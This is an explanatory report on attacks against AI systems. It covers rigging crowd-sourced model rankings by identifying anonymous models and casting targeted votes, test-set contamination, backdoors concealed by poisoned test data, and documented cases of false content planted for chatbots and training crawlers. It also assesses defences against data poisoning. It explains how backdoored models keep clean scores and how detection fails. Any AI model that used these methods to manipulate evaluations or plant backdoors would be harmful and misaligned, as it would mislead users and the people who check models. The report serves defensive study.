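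Their second method used ordinary prompts. For each prompt, they collected 50 answers from each of 22 models and trained a simple classifier to recognise the target model from the words it used. With the best prompts, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time for most models, compared with 50% for guessing. Prompts about maths or code, and prompts in languages other than English, worked particularly well.

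The researchers then simulated an attack on a copy of the ranking built from about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker voted for the target when the classifier recognised it and otherwise abstained. An interaction is any prompt the attacker sends, whether or not a vote follows.

| Target model | Change in place | Votes it already had | Attacker's votes | Attacker's interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
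| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3rd to 2nd | 77,509 | 903 | 60,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

The number of interactions measures effort better than the number of votes, because any one model appears in fewer than 2% of battles. The paper says that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but its results include exceptions, such as the 3,125 votes needed to move GPT-4o from third to fourth.

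The vote counts also seem to leave out the attacker's mistakes. The simulation assumes that the classifier raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Over 45,000 interactions, that would lead to more than 2,000 votes for the wrong model, about three times the 696 reported.

Building the classifier cost about $440, which would be nearly the whole cost of attacking a site with no defences. Chatbot Arena had defences, and its operators told the researchers they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) suggests that anonymity is also weak for image generators. *InterPol* (2026) reports that better identification reduces the number of interactions an attacker needs, again in offline simulations.

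### Voting on other models' battles

An attacker can help the target model even by voting in matchups where it doesn't appear. Suppose a rival ranked just above the target is matched against a weak model. A vote for the weak model lowers the rival's rating and helps the target overtake it.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated this on a similar set of 1.7 million votes. With 20,000 new votes, an attacker who voted only when the target appeared moved it up about four places on average, and one who voted in every battle moved it up about ten. They count every battle as a vote, so their 20,000 votes correspond to 20,000 interactions in the table. They write in their abstract that hundreds of votes are enough to improve a ranking, but the ten-place gains came with 20,000.

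Those results assume that the attacker always knows which models are answering. When the researchers hid the names in half the battles, the gain fell to between four and six places. Adding 100,000 honest votes made little difference.

A more realistic simulation used 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and a classifier that had to identify both models in each pair. The average gain was about five places for an attacker with the full voting history and about three for one with only the published ratings. Arena releases some of its voting data so that others can check the ranking, but the same data can help an attacker choose votes.

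In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues found that the number of dishonest votes needed to change a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. In a set of about 100,000 votes, up to 10,000 dishonest ones raised some models by as many as 20 places. Arena's main ranking, for text, now has more than 5 million votes, so a similar attack would take about 500,000. Its code and search rankings have around 100,000 votes each, so they are much easier to manipulate.

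### What Arena does about it

When Huang and colleagues wrote their paper, Chatbot Arena already used bot detection, rate limits and checks for malicious users. It was adding login and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors.

As of April 2026, Arena publishes its ranking code and lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes (Arena, 2026). According to Arena's *FAQ*, people may vote as often as they like, but a vote counts only if they cast it before seeing the models' names. Neither document mentions bot detection, login or checks on voters, so it is unclear which of the 2025 measures are still in use.

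A minimum of 1,000 votes gives little protection against rigging. By the earlier calculation, 100 dishonest wins would add 32 points to an average model with 1,000 honest votes. Arena may also show new models more often, which would save the attacker time.

Arena lets companies privately test several versions of a model before release. If each version gets 1,000 votes, its rating varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the highest-rated of ten equally good versions would appear about 17 points better than it is. Arena marks such scores as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after release, which should remove this advantage.

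Other objections to private testing are harder to settle. Researchers analysed 2 million battles and concluded that private testing and more frequent sampling gave some companies' models an unfair advantage, in work that the AI company Cohere presents on its website. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes some of the claims and says LMArena shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. This dispute is about advantages that model makers can gain without fake voters.

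### Choosing the questions

Arena's visitors write the prompts and judge the answers. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, an attacker can raise its ranking by repeatedly asking questions in Hungarian and voting honestly. Like a clean-label attack, this leaves no false judgement for a checker to find.

Fleisig and colleagues simulated this by adding up to 10,000 extra battles in whichever language suited the target model best. Some models rose by as many as 15 places, including Reka Core, which moved from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts. Choosing prompts by features such as creativity or mathematical content worked about as well and would be harder to notice.

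The simulation may exaggerate the effect. The extra battles were copies of existing ones, and a language needed only 20 battles to qualify. A model can do well in 20 battles by luck, and copying them hundreds of times turns that luck into a large lead. The model might have no advantage on new prompts in the same language.

The researchers suggest grouping prompts and giving each group equal weight. This limits how much an attacker can gain by flooding the site with one kind of prompt, but it makes rare groups more attractive targets. If 40 languages each receive 2.5% of the weight, a language with 20 battles out of 100,000 counts 125 times as much as before. An attacker could then dominate that language with a few dozen prompts.

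People who submit models can influence the ranking too. Adding ten copies of a model that a target model beats especially often raised the target by up to 15 places. Fleisig and colleagues tested a formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. It cut the largest gain to eight places, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

In a crowd-sourced test with fixed answers, an attacker could plant easy questions or wrong answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and a rival model gets 810 right while the attacker's model gets 800. The attacker adds 30 questions on which only their model matches the answer key. The attacker's model now scores 80.6% and the rival 78.6%. The submitted answers don't need to be correct, because the attacker can train the model to give them.

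### Test answers in the training data

A fixed test can also become too easy without an attacker. Someone might post its questions and answers in a forum or a public code repository, a crawler copies the page, and a developer trains on it. This is called contamination. If a model has memorised a share $c$ of the answers and gets a share $a$ of the others right, its score is

$$c + (1 - c)\,a.$$

A model that would otherwise score 60% on a test gets 68% if it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions. Developers can search their training data for the test's exact wording and remove matches, but this may miss translations, paraphrases and videos that explain the answers.

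Contamination leaves the test itself correct, and a new set of similar questions would reveal the model's real ability. Planted questions damage the test, so even a model that has never seen them gets a misleading score. Deliberate cheating can also look like contamination. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* cites Suri and colleagues, who showed that people can manipulate benchmark rankings by submitting models trained directly on the test set.

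Visitors to Arena keep writing new prompts, which makes its test harder to memorise. However, Arena shares conversations with companies testing unreleased models, to help them improve those models. A company could use these conversations to prepare its model for the kinds of question visitors tend to ask, which may raise the model's ranking more than its usefulness elsewhere.

### When the test shares the poison

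A backdoored model usually keeps its clean accuracy because most of its training examples are ordinary and reward the right answer. The trigger is absent from those examples, so the model can learn the attacker's exception without giving up the general rule. Its score on a test is

$$\text{accuracy} = (1 - q)\,A_{\text{clean}} + q\,A_{\text{trigger}},$$

where $q$ is the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy on ordinary inputs, and $A_{\text{trigger}}$ is the accuracy on triggered ones. If the trigger never appears in the test, $q$ is zero and the backdoor has no effect on the score.

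Developers often create a test set by randomly setting aside part of the data they collected, so the test set can contain poisoned examples too. Suppose 1% of the test images are stop signs with a yellow square. The model is 90% accurate on ordinary signs, but it classifies 90% of the altered signs as speed limit signs. If the test labels are correct, the model scores about 89.2% overall. If the attacker also labelled the altered signs as speed limit signs in the test set, those wrong answers count as right and the score is 90%.

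An attacker doesn't have to change any labels when the false cue is a real object. In the billboard experiment, pictures beside the road matched the colour of the traffic lights while the simulated cars collected data, and the attacker swapped the pictures later. Patel and colleagues don't report how the poisoned model would have done in test drives on the same streets before the swap, but it would probably have passed, because the pictures would still have matched the lights. They would have helped the model most where the lights were hard to see.

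In that case, the model might have scored about as well as the one retrained on clean data, and the developer would have had no warning of the mistakes the model would make after the swap.

A random split of the recordings would hide the problem just as well. Images recorded a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical. If some go into the training set and others into the test set, the test scenes will be almost the same as the training scenes, with the same billboards.

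### Tests that are harder to manipulate

A private test set keeps answers off the web and prevents strangers from adding questions. But outsiders can't check it for mistakes and have to trust whoever runs it. Testing a model on its maker's own servers also reveals the questions to the maker, so the organiser has to keep paying for new ones.

A developer of driving systems can choose test streets after training ends and exclude any that appear in the training data. An attacker would then have to guess the new streets or put billboards almost everywhere. But the developer must pay for new drives and labels, and the results are harder to compare with those of earlier models tested on other streets.

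Testing a model on new streets doesn't expose every false cue. If every traffic light in its training data had a billboard beside it, the model might fail at a light without one, because it never had to rely on the lamp. But if only a few lights had billboards, the model could read ordinary lamps well and still misread a light beside the wrong picture. Retesting on the original streets later would reveal this only if the attacker had already swapped the pictures, and an attacker could wait until the new software was in use.

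Votes are easier to trust when the organiser knows more about the voters. TTS Arena, which ranks text-to-speech systems, requires people to sign in with an account at least 30 days old, according to TTS Arena's *Voting*. It updates the public ratings only when the text comes unchanged from its own pool of prompts, so visitors can't influence the ranking by writing prompts that favour one system. This also limits the ranking to the kinds of text in the pool.

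Expert voters and fixed questions may also make a ranking more stable. The Decoder reports that researchers from MIT and IBM looked for the votes that most affected rankings. Removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first in Chatbot Arena. In MT-bench, which uses 80 prepared questions and expert judges, it took 92 of 3,355. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the result also depends on how close the top two models were, and in Chatbot Arena they were two versions of GPT-4. Experts cost more than volunteers, and Huang and colleagues point out that findings from a selected group may not apply to ordinary use.

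Checks on individual voters have their own drawbacks. Huang and colleagues suggest capping each account's activity, perhaps at the median user's level, which would restrict the more active half of honest users. With a cap of 20 interactions, an attacker who needed 45,000 would have to obtain 2,250 accounts.

The organiser could also reject repeated prompts, which would force the attacker to train a classifier for each new one. Huang and colleagues estimate the cost at about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for 45,000 interactions. But the classifier that Min and colleagues built could recognise models from their answers to prompts it hadn't seen in training, including answers taken from Chatbot Arena. An attacker with such a classifier would avoid much of that expense.

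Looking for suspicious votes catches careless attackers. A check that compares each user with normal voting patterns detected attackers who voted at random when their target model was absent, but missed those who voted in line with the public ranking. In one of Min and colleagues' tests, discarding votes for unlikely winners still let the target model rise six or seven places. Discarding these votes also removes honest votes for weaker models that happened to give a better answer, which makes the stronger models look further ahead than they are.

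The most direct test for a false cue is to change it while keeping the right answer the same. For traffic lights, a developer can remove the billboard, swap its picture, or cover everything except the lamp, then check whether the model still names the right colour. Testing 100 kinds of roadside object with each of three light colours in 20 scenes takes 6,000 images, which are much easier to produce in a simulator than on a road. The developer also has to think of testing the right object, and testing pairs of objects would take many times more images.

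## Has anyone done this to deployed systems?

People have planted false content where AI systems would find it, and deployed chatbots have repeated some of it. Public cases of planted content changing a deployed model through training are much harder to find. A complete case would establish that somebody planted the content, that a deployed system repeated it or changed its behaviour, that training rather than retrieval was the cause, and that somebody was harmed.

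| Case | Content planted? | System affected? | Caused by training? | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bixonimania, an invented eye condition (2024) | Yes | Yes, several chatbots | Unknown, and unlikely for the earliest answers | A journal paper presented it as real |
| False web page about hot-dog eating (2026) | Yes | Yes, within 24 hours | Almost certainly not | None |
| Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites | Yes | Yes, at disputed rates | Not shown | False answers, with unknown effects on readers |
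| Poison Fountain, corrupted code for crawlers (2026) | Yes | No public evidence | No public evidence | None known |
| Altered ransomware files on VirusTotal (2020) | Yes | Antivirus products mislabelled files | Claimed, but not shown | Probably some wasted effort |

The evidence is similarly incomplete for the mass false reports to Gmail and the corruption of Tay, since neither Google nor Microsoft has shown publicly that the attackers changed a model's parameters.

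### An eye condition that doesn't exist

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a condition called bixonimania. It supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids and came from the blue light of screens. The team described it in two blog posts, the first on 16 March, and in two papers on a preprint server, a site for studies that have not been peer reviewed. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show her students and others how information from the web gets into a chatbot's answers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

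The papers were openly absurd. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one paper includes the sentence "This entire paper is made up." The second paper, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and lists the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation and the Galactic Triad among its funders. It sorts people into skin types Q to Z on a medical scale that runs only from I to VI.

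Most of *Bixonimania* nevertheless reads like ordinary medical prose. The abstract has group sizes, measurements and p-values, and its only jokes take some knowledge to notice. It would probably pass filters based on how a document is written, like those that let faulty code through in the study of anti-crawler tools by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues.

By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these responses answered questions that named the condition, but others answered questions about eyelid colour and blue light, so someone who had never heard of bixonimania could have received it as a possible diagnosis.

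The invention also reached a medical journal, *Cureus*. In November 2024 it published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. One sentence in the discussion section presents bixonimania as an emerging form of the problem and cites a source. *Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* asked about it. *Nature* published its report on 7 April, and the preprint server withdrew the second paper three days later, 23 months after posting it.

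Nobody appears to have reported that the false diagnosis harmed a patient. A popular thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania, but aicentral's newsletter article *Bixonimania* traced that number to OpenAI's estimate of daily ChatGPT use for health questions in general.

### Did the chatbots learn it or look it up?

The aicentral article also states that training pipelines took in the preprints, but it gives no test that would distinguish training from retrieval. The dates suggest that the earliest answers did not come from training. The first blog post was at most six weeks old in April 2024. The first preprint appeared on 26 April and the second on 6 May, so the second can't have contributed to any answer given in April.

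A model can't learn about a new page until its developer trains it again (Brave, *API glossary*), and developers usually stop collecting data months before they release a model. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (metehan, 2026) lists a gap of nearly five months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and about sixteen months for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both models are recent, but a gap of only a few weeks would have been surprisingly short in 2024 too. A chatbot connected to a search engine could have found the blog posts as soon as the search engine indexed them.

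Language models sometimes invent a plausible explanation when a question assumes that something exists, so some answers may have involved neither training nor retrieval. If somebody asks whether blue light causes bixonimania, a model can agree and elaborate without having seen the word before. This can't explain answers that used the name when the question hadn't mentioned it.

Later answers are harder to explain by dates alone. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* suggests that several chatbots would still have offered the diagnosis in 2025. By then, developers could have trained new models on the blog posts, the preprints and the journal paper. Several chatbots began to give corrected answers after *Nature*'s report. Retrieval of the news coverage would easily explain this change, although the companies could also have corrected the answers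 themselves.

### A hot-dog champion in 24 hours

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking to people who asked about the subject, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

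That is far too fast for ordinary pre-training. Some models, such as Cursor's coding models, are retrained within hours, but they learn from how people use the product, and nothing suggests that these chatbots learned a new web page that way. Retrieval easily explains the result. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* calls the method a modern version of search engine optimisation, which means designing pages to rank highly in search results. It also notes that almost nobody had been searching for this topic, so the page had hardly any competition.

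The answers changed as other pages appeared. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a rival article that put her first, but a chatbot continued to name Germain. He thinks this was because the BBC and several blogs had repeated his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. On 25 February, a commenter on security writer Bruce Schneier's post about the test quoted an answer from the chatbot Grok that described the original page as deliberately fake. A model that had learned the claim in training would not normally start giving corrected answers within weeks.

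Despite its title, Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) describes a test that almost certainly worked through retrieval rather than training. Google and OpenAI could therefore have stopped the false answers quickly by no longer showing the page to their chatbots.

Retrieval can still do harm, and businesses have a motive to exploit it. Germain found chatbots drawing on self-promotional pages for financial advice and on a company's fake study for reviews of a medical product. He also cites research on requests for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it.

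### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because few people visit the sites, the non-profit suggested that the articles might be meant for the crawlers that supply language models, and called this "LLM grooming".

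NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested the idea in an audit published in March 2025. It took 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 answers, about 33% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% gave no answer. Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles, and 56 answers, or 12%, linked to them directly.

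Alyukov and colleagues replied in August 2025 with *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Of the 416 answers they collected from four chatbots, only 5% repeated disinformation. Another measure was how often the chatbots cited Pravda sites, which they did in 8% of answers, usually with a warning that the source was unreliable or disputed. They cited these sites mainly when asked about subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers call such gaps data voids and argue that these explain the citations better than successful manipulation of the models does.

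The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between 33% and 5%. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written as if by a user who wanted help spreading the claim. If every chatbot had complied with those requests and rejected the claim otherwise, the overall rate would have been 33%. That probably isn't exactly what happened, but it shows that the 33% figure is a poor estimate of how often chatbots repeat the claim to someone who asks an honest question.

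Data voids and manipulation can also occur together, since someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a claim can exploit a void by choosing a subject few others have written about, as Germain did with hot dogs. The reply's stronger point is about the remedy. If data voids contribute to the problem, reliable coverage of neglected subjects should reduce it, whatever the network's owners intended.

Neither audit shows that Pravda articles changed a model's parameters. Answers that link directly to recent articles appear to come from retrieval. An answer without a link could come from training on Pravda, from training on another site that carried the same claim, or from a search whose results the chatbot didn't cite. The network copies much of its material from Russian state media and Telegram channels, so a model that learned a claim in training might not have been trained on Pravda's copy.

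### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain asks website owners to add links that lead crawlers to corrupted training data. The data include code with subtle errors meant to damage language models trained on it. The technology news site The Register reported on the project in January 2026. The organisers are anonymous and say they want to harm machine intelligence, which they consider a threat to humanity. They told The Register that some of them work at large American AI companies, but outsiders can't easily check this.

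The people behind Poison Fountain took encouragement from the 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues, but that result concerns a backdoor with a rare trigger, so it gives the project little support. Poison Fountain is an availability attack, meant to make a model worse at programming in general. The model also trains on an enormous amount of working code, which counteracts the faulty code, so the percentage of files that are poisoned probably matters far more than the number. If a developer trains on 100 million code files, 250 faulty ones make up 0.00025% of the total, and people already publish far more broken code than that by accident.

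Developers who can obtain the corrupted text can also collect thousands of samples and train a filter on them, which is how researchers learned to detect Nightshade. If the poison is code, they can also run it and discard what fails, although subtle errors may pass simple tests.

Another objection is that, if the project succeeded, the model's slightly wrong code would harm the programmers who trust it and the people who use their software, including people who share the organisers' fears. The organisers could answer that a less reliable model is also less dangerous. But faulty code can end up controlling something important before anybody notices that the model has become worse.

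There is no public evidence that Poison Fountain has changed any model. The closest evidence is the study of anti-crawler tools by Zhang and colleagues, which traced how far the tools' output spread but did not measure its effect on a trained model.

### Altered ransomware on VirusTotal

One older case is closer to poisoning in the strict sense. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists it as *VirusTotal Poisoning* and dates it to 2020. VirusTotal runs any submitted file through dozens of antivirus products and shares the results with security companies, many of which use such files to train their detectors.

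Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Somebody had submitted many samples in a short time. The samples' code was between 74% and 98% similar, and every sample had the same compile time, which is when the program was built from its source code. The researchers concluded that somebody had made the samples from one original with metame, a tool that automatically rewrites a program's instructions. Many of the altered samples would not run, but several antivirus companies classified them as the same ransomware.

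If a company then trained its detector on these files, the detector could learn a spurious correlation between the traces metame leaves and the label "ransomware", and might flag harmless programs rewritten with the same tool.

According to ATLAS, the samples poisoned the data that detectors learn from. It seems well established that the files were submitted, but not that they changed a model, because a detector may recognise an altered file from its resemblance to the original, without any retraining. To show that the files had changed a detector, a company would have to compare versions trained with and without them, and the ATLAS entry includes no such comparison. It also doesn't establish who submitted the files or why.

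### Driving and video models

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone poisoning a deployed driving or video model through contributed data. Outsiders have fooled deployed systems of both kinds, and F4mi's hidden subtitles corrupted video summaries on a real platform, but none of these attacks is known to have changed a trained model. The billboard attack and the poisoned traffic manoeuvres have been tested only in simulators or on edited datasets. Many people have downloaded Nightshade, so image generators' training data may well include altered artwork, but nobody has published a measurement of its effect on a commercial model.

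A poisoned driving model would be especially hard to recognise from outside. If a car misreads one traffic light, the cause could be glare, a dirty lens, an unusual lamp or ordinary gaps in its training data. An investigator can examine the car's recordings of the incident, but to attribute the error to poisoning they would also need the training clips from months earlier and some evidence that someone had staged the scenes in them.

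### How to trace an error to training

Outsiders can get part of the way. They can turn off a model's access to search and ask the same question many times, without using the name of the planted claim. If the model gives the planted answer 1% of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once in 300 attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

They can then repeat the test on a model whose training data ended before anyone planted the claim. For bixonimania, they could ask about sore, pink eyelids after a day at a screen, using one model with a cutoff before March 2024 and one with a later cutoff. If only the later model gives the invented diagnosis, training is the likely cause.

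Even this would not identify the page responsible. A model trained in 2025 could have learned about bixonimania from a blog post, a preprint, the *Cureus* paper or another chatbot's answer posted online. To prove that one set of pages caused the error, a developer would have to train the model twice, with and without those pages, and compare the results. Academic researchers do this with small models. For a large commercial model, a second full training run would be extremely expensive, and only the developer has the data.

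### Why so few confirmed cases exist

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check whether a poisoned page was in it. A company that reported poison in its own model would be admitting to customers that the model had been unreliable, and companies facing lawsuits over scraped material have another reason not to discuss what they trained on. A company could instead fix the problem quietly in the next version, which would leave no evidence for outsiders to find.

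Suppose that $n$ attacks have succeeded and that each has an independent chance $d$ of being discovered, traced to training and made public. The chance that the public has heard of none is

$$(1-d)^n.$$

If $d$ is 2%, thirty successful attacks would leave no public case about 55% of the time. If $d$ were 20%, thirty attacks would almost certainly have produced at least one confirmed case. Nobody knows $d$, so this doesn't show that thirty attacks, or even one, have taken place.

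The value of $d$ depends on the attack. When poisoning makes a model worse for everyone, users complain and the developer's routine tests give lower scores. A backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger, and testers are unlikely to guess it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ three-token sequences, and a tester trying a million a second would need about 32 years to try them all. The lack of public cases is therefore reasonable evidence that nobody has badly damaged a popular model through poisoning, but very weak evidence about whether any deployed model contains a backdoor.

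## What can be done before training starts?

Nobody can test a finished model for every possible trigger, so developers have good reason to keep poison out of the training data. They can check that data hasn't changed, limit how much each contributor supplies, or try to recognise bad examples, though each measure stops only some attacks.

### Checking that a file hasn't changed

A cryptographic hash function $H$ turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. Carlini and colleagues recommend SHA-256, which produces 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The maintainer of an image dataset computes $h_i = H(x_i)$ for the picture $x_i$ at each address and publishes $h_i$ with the caption. A user who later downloads a picture $x_i'$ keeps it only if $H(x_i') = h_i$. This stops split-view poisoning, because someone who takes over an expired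 domain can't serve a new picture that matches the published hash.

Changing even one byte of a file changes its hash, so the check rejects a photograph that has been saved again at a slightly different quality, even if people can't see the difference. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 download of Conceptual Captions 3M with what the same addresses served in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online, although most of the changes were probably harmless.

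A perceptual hash gives similar strings for pictures that look alike, so a check based on it would keep most resized photographs. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider this check a real defence.

Hashes also protect only people whose software checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub published hashes before the study, but among the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one verified them. A picture that was already poisoned when the maintainer collected it will still pass the hash check.

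### Shuffling or delaying snapshots

Hashes don't suit Wikipedia, where articles are supposed to change. Carlini and colleagues instead suggest copying articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when the snapshot will reach a given page. In their data, editors took an average of 2.5 hours to reverse a bad edit on English Wikipedia. If the snapshot takes 24 hours, the chance of catching such an edit is about

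$$\frac{2.5}{24} \approx 10\%.$$

The 10% isn't comparable with the 6.5% of articles that they estimated an attacker could alter under the old fixed order, because the 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate of the attacker's success and the 10% is a rough average. An attacker who keeps restoring the edit from new accounts would do better than 10%.

Their more thorough suggestion is to copy each article, wait a day, and then apply any corrections that trusted editors have made. Editors reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so about 10% survive the wait. Only trusted editors' corrections should count, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. A developer can easily wait a day, but the delay doesn't help if nobody notices a falsehood, which is more likely in a little-read article or a language with few editors.

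Most of the web has no trusted editors who could remove poisoned content before developers collect it. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. An attacker would then have to control more sites, but the rule would also exclude true information that few people have published. Repetition is also weak evidence when sites copy each other. For example, the roughly 150 sites in the Pravda network could easily make one claim look widely accepted.

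Graf and colleagues suggest comparing successive crawls of the same page and treating newly added comments as riskier than the rest, but they haven't tested this.

### What a signature proves

To sign a file, a contributor combines its hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the key's owner signed this exact file. This stops an attacker from altering stored data unnoticed or passing off their own pictures as a hospital's.

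A valid signature doesn't show that the data are harmless. An attacker can sign poisoned pictures with their own key. A car can also sign its recording of a traffic light beside an attacker's billboard, and the signature will be valid because the scene was real.

Signatures are more useful as part of a provenance record, which shows where each item came from and who changed it. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other security agencies, recommends keeping this record in a signed database that people can add to but not rewrite. Anyone who revises an item should sign the new version, and the developer should stop a training run if the database fails its check. A developer who discovers one poisoned example can use the record to find everything else from the same source. The record takes storage and staff time to maintain, and for an anonymous web page it may contain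 little more than an address and a date.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, proposes keeping a tamper-proof record of all training data. The main purpose is to stop an employee or hacker from secretly adding data. Poisoned data from a public web page would be recorded like any other data, so the developer would still have to detect it. The note proposes experiments but reports no results.

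### Limiting what each contributor can supply

Suppose an attack needs $k$ poisoned examples in the final dataset, each account may submit $c$, and a share $s$ of submissions survives filtering. The number of accounts needed is

$$n = \frac{k}{c\,s}.$$

A cap on how many documents each account can submit gives much more protection than the same cap applied after filtering. Suppose an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents in the finished dataset and 4% of submissions survive filtering, which is about what Graf and colleagues found for pages with comments. The attacker must then submit 6,250 documents, which takes 1,250 accounts if each can submit five. If the developer applies the cap after filtering instead, failed attempts don't count towards it, and 50 accounts are enough.

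A cap on examples per account can also backfire. If 900 honest users contribute two examples each and another 100 contribute 200 each, the platform has 21,800 honest examples, and an attacker who adds 200 controls 0.9% of the data. A cap of ten examples per account cuts the honest total to 2,800. An attacker with one account then controls only 0.4% of the data, but one who spreads the same 200 examples over 20 accounts controls 6.7%, about seven times the share without a cap.

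For that reason, caps work best when new accounts are hard to get. A platform can check identities, but this excludes people who need to remain anonymous, and an attacker can still pay real people to contribute. It can also make new accounts wait before their contributions count. If moderators detect 2% of the remaining fake accounts each day, about 55% survive a 30-day wait and 16% survive a 90-day wait. An attacker who needs 50 working accounts would have to open about 92 with a 30-day wait and 308 with a 90-day wait. But a patient attacker can open them well in advance, and honest newcomers have to wait too.

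Developers who crawl the web usually can't tell which accounts wrote the text on other people's sites. They can cap how much text they take from each site, but this does little against someone who comments on thousands of sites, and a low cap would remove nearly all of Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues suggest several other defences, none of which they tested. Site owners could require logins and limit how often people post, while developers could remove comments or filter them separately from the main text. Removing comments would stop this attack completely, but would also discard useful discussions.

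A car maker could apply the same idea to places. If it keeps at most 20 recordings from any one junction, an attacker who needs 1,000 poisoned recordings must put synchronised billboards at 50 junctions. A limit on recordings of any one vehicle would force an attacker who stages manoeuvres to use more cars. The maker would have to recognise vehicles across recordings, probably by their number plates, which raises privacy problems. The junction limit would also leave it with less data from difficult junctions, where it may need the most.

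### Rejecting examples that make a model worse

The defence that Nelson and colleagues tested on a spam filter is known as RONI. It rejects an example $x$ if

$$A(T \cup \{x\}) < A(T) - \tau.$$

Here $T$ is a small training set, $A$ is the resulting model's accuracy on a trusted test, and $\tau$ is the largest drop in accuracy the developer will tolerate. RONI caught the dictionary attack because each attack email noticeably lowered accuracy on its own.

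This method is much less suitable for backdoors. The trusted test contains no trigger, so a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one. When an attack needs hundreds of poisoned examples, each one may also have too small an effect to measure. The developer also has to retrain the model for every candidate. If one small training run takes a second, a million candidates take more than 11 days. NIST notes that later methods reduced the computation needed, but retraining a large language model for each document is not feasible.

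### Looking for examples that stand out

**Spectral signatures** are traces that poisoned examples can leave in a model's internal features. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, takes all the examples with one label, and records the features $f(x_i)$ that the model computes for each. Let $\mu$ be the average of these features and $v$ the direction in which they vary most. Each example gets the score

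$$s_i = \big((f(x_i) - \mu)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again. If the class "speed limit" contains stop signs with yellow squares, the altered pictures may form a group apart from the real speed-limit signs. The line between the two groups then becomes the main direction of variation, and the altered pictures lie far along it.

Whether this happens depends on how much of the class is poisoned. If the two groups have the same ordinary variance $\sigma^2$ and their centres are a distance $d$ apart, the variance along the line between them is

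$$\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,d^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $d = 10$, a poisoned share of 5% adds 4.75, which is easy to see. A share of 0.1% adds only 0.1, which ordinary variation can hide.

NIST's summary of published results fits this calculation. Methods that look for outliers among internal features have worked well on image networks, and they do better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data. However, Severi and colleagues, whose work NIST cites, found that spectral signatures and a related method that clusters features both failed against clean-label backdoors in malware detectors. Using spectral signatures also requires an extra training run and discards some unusual but honest examples.

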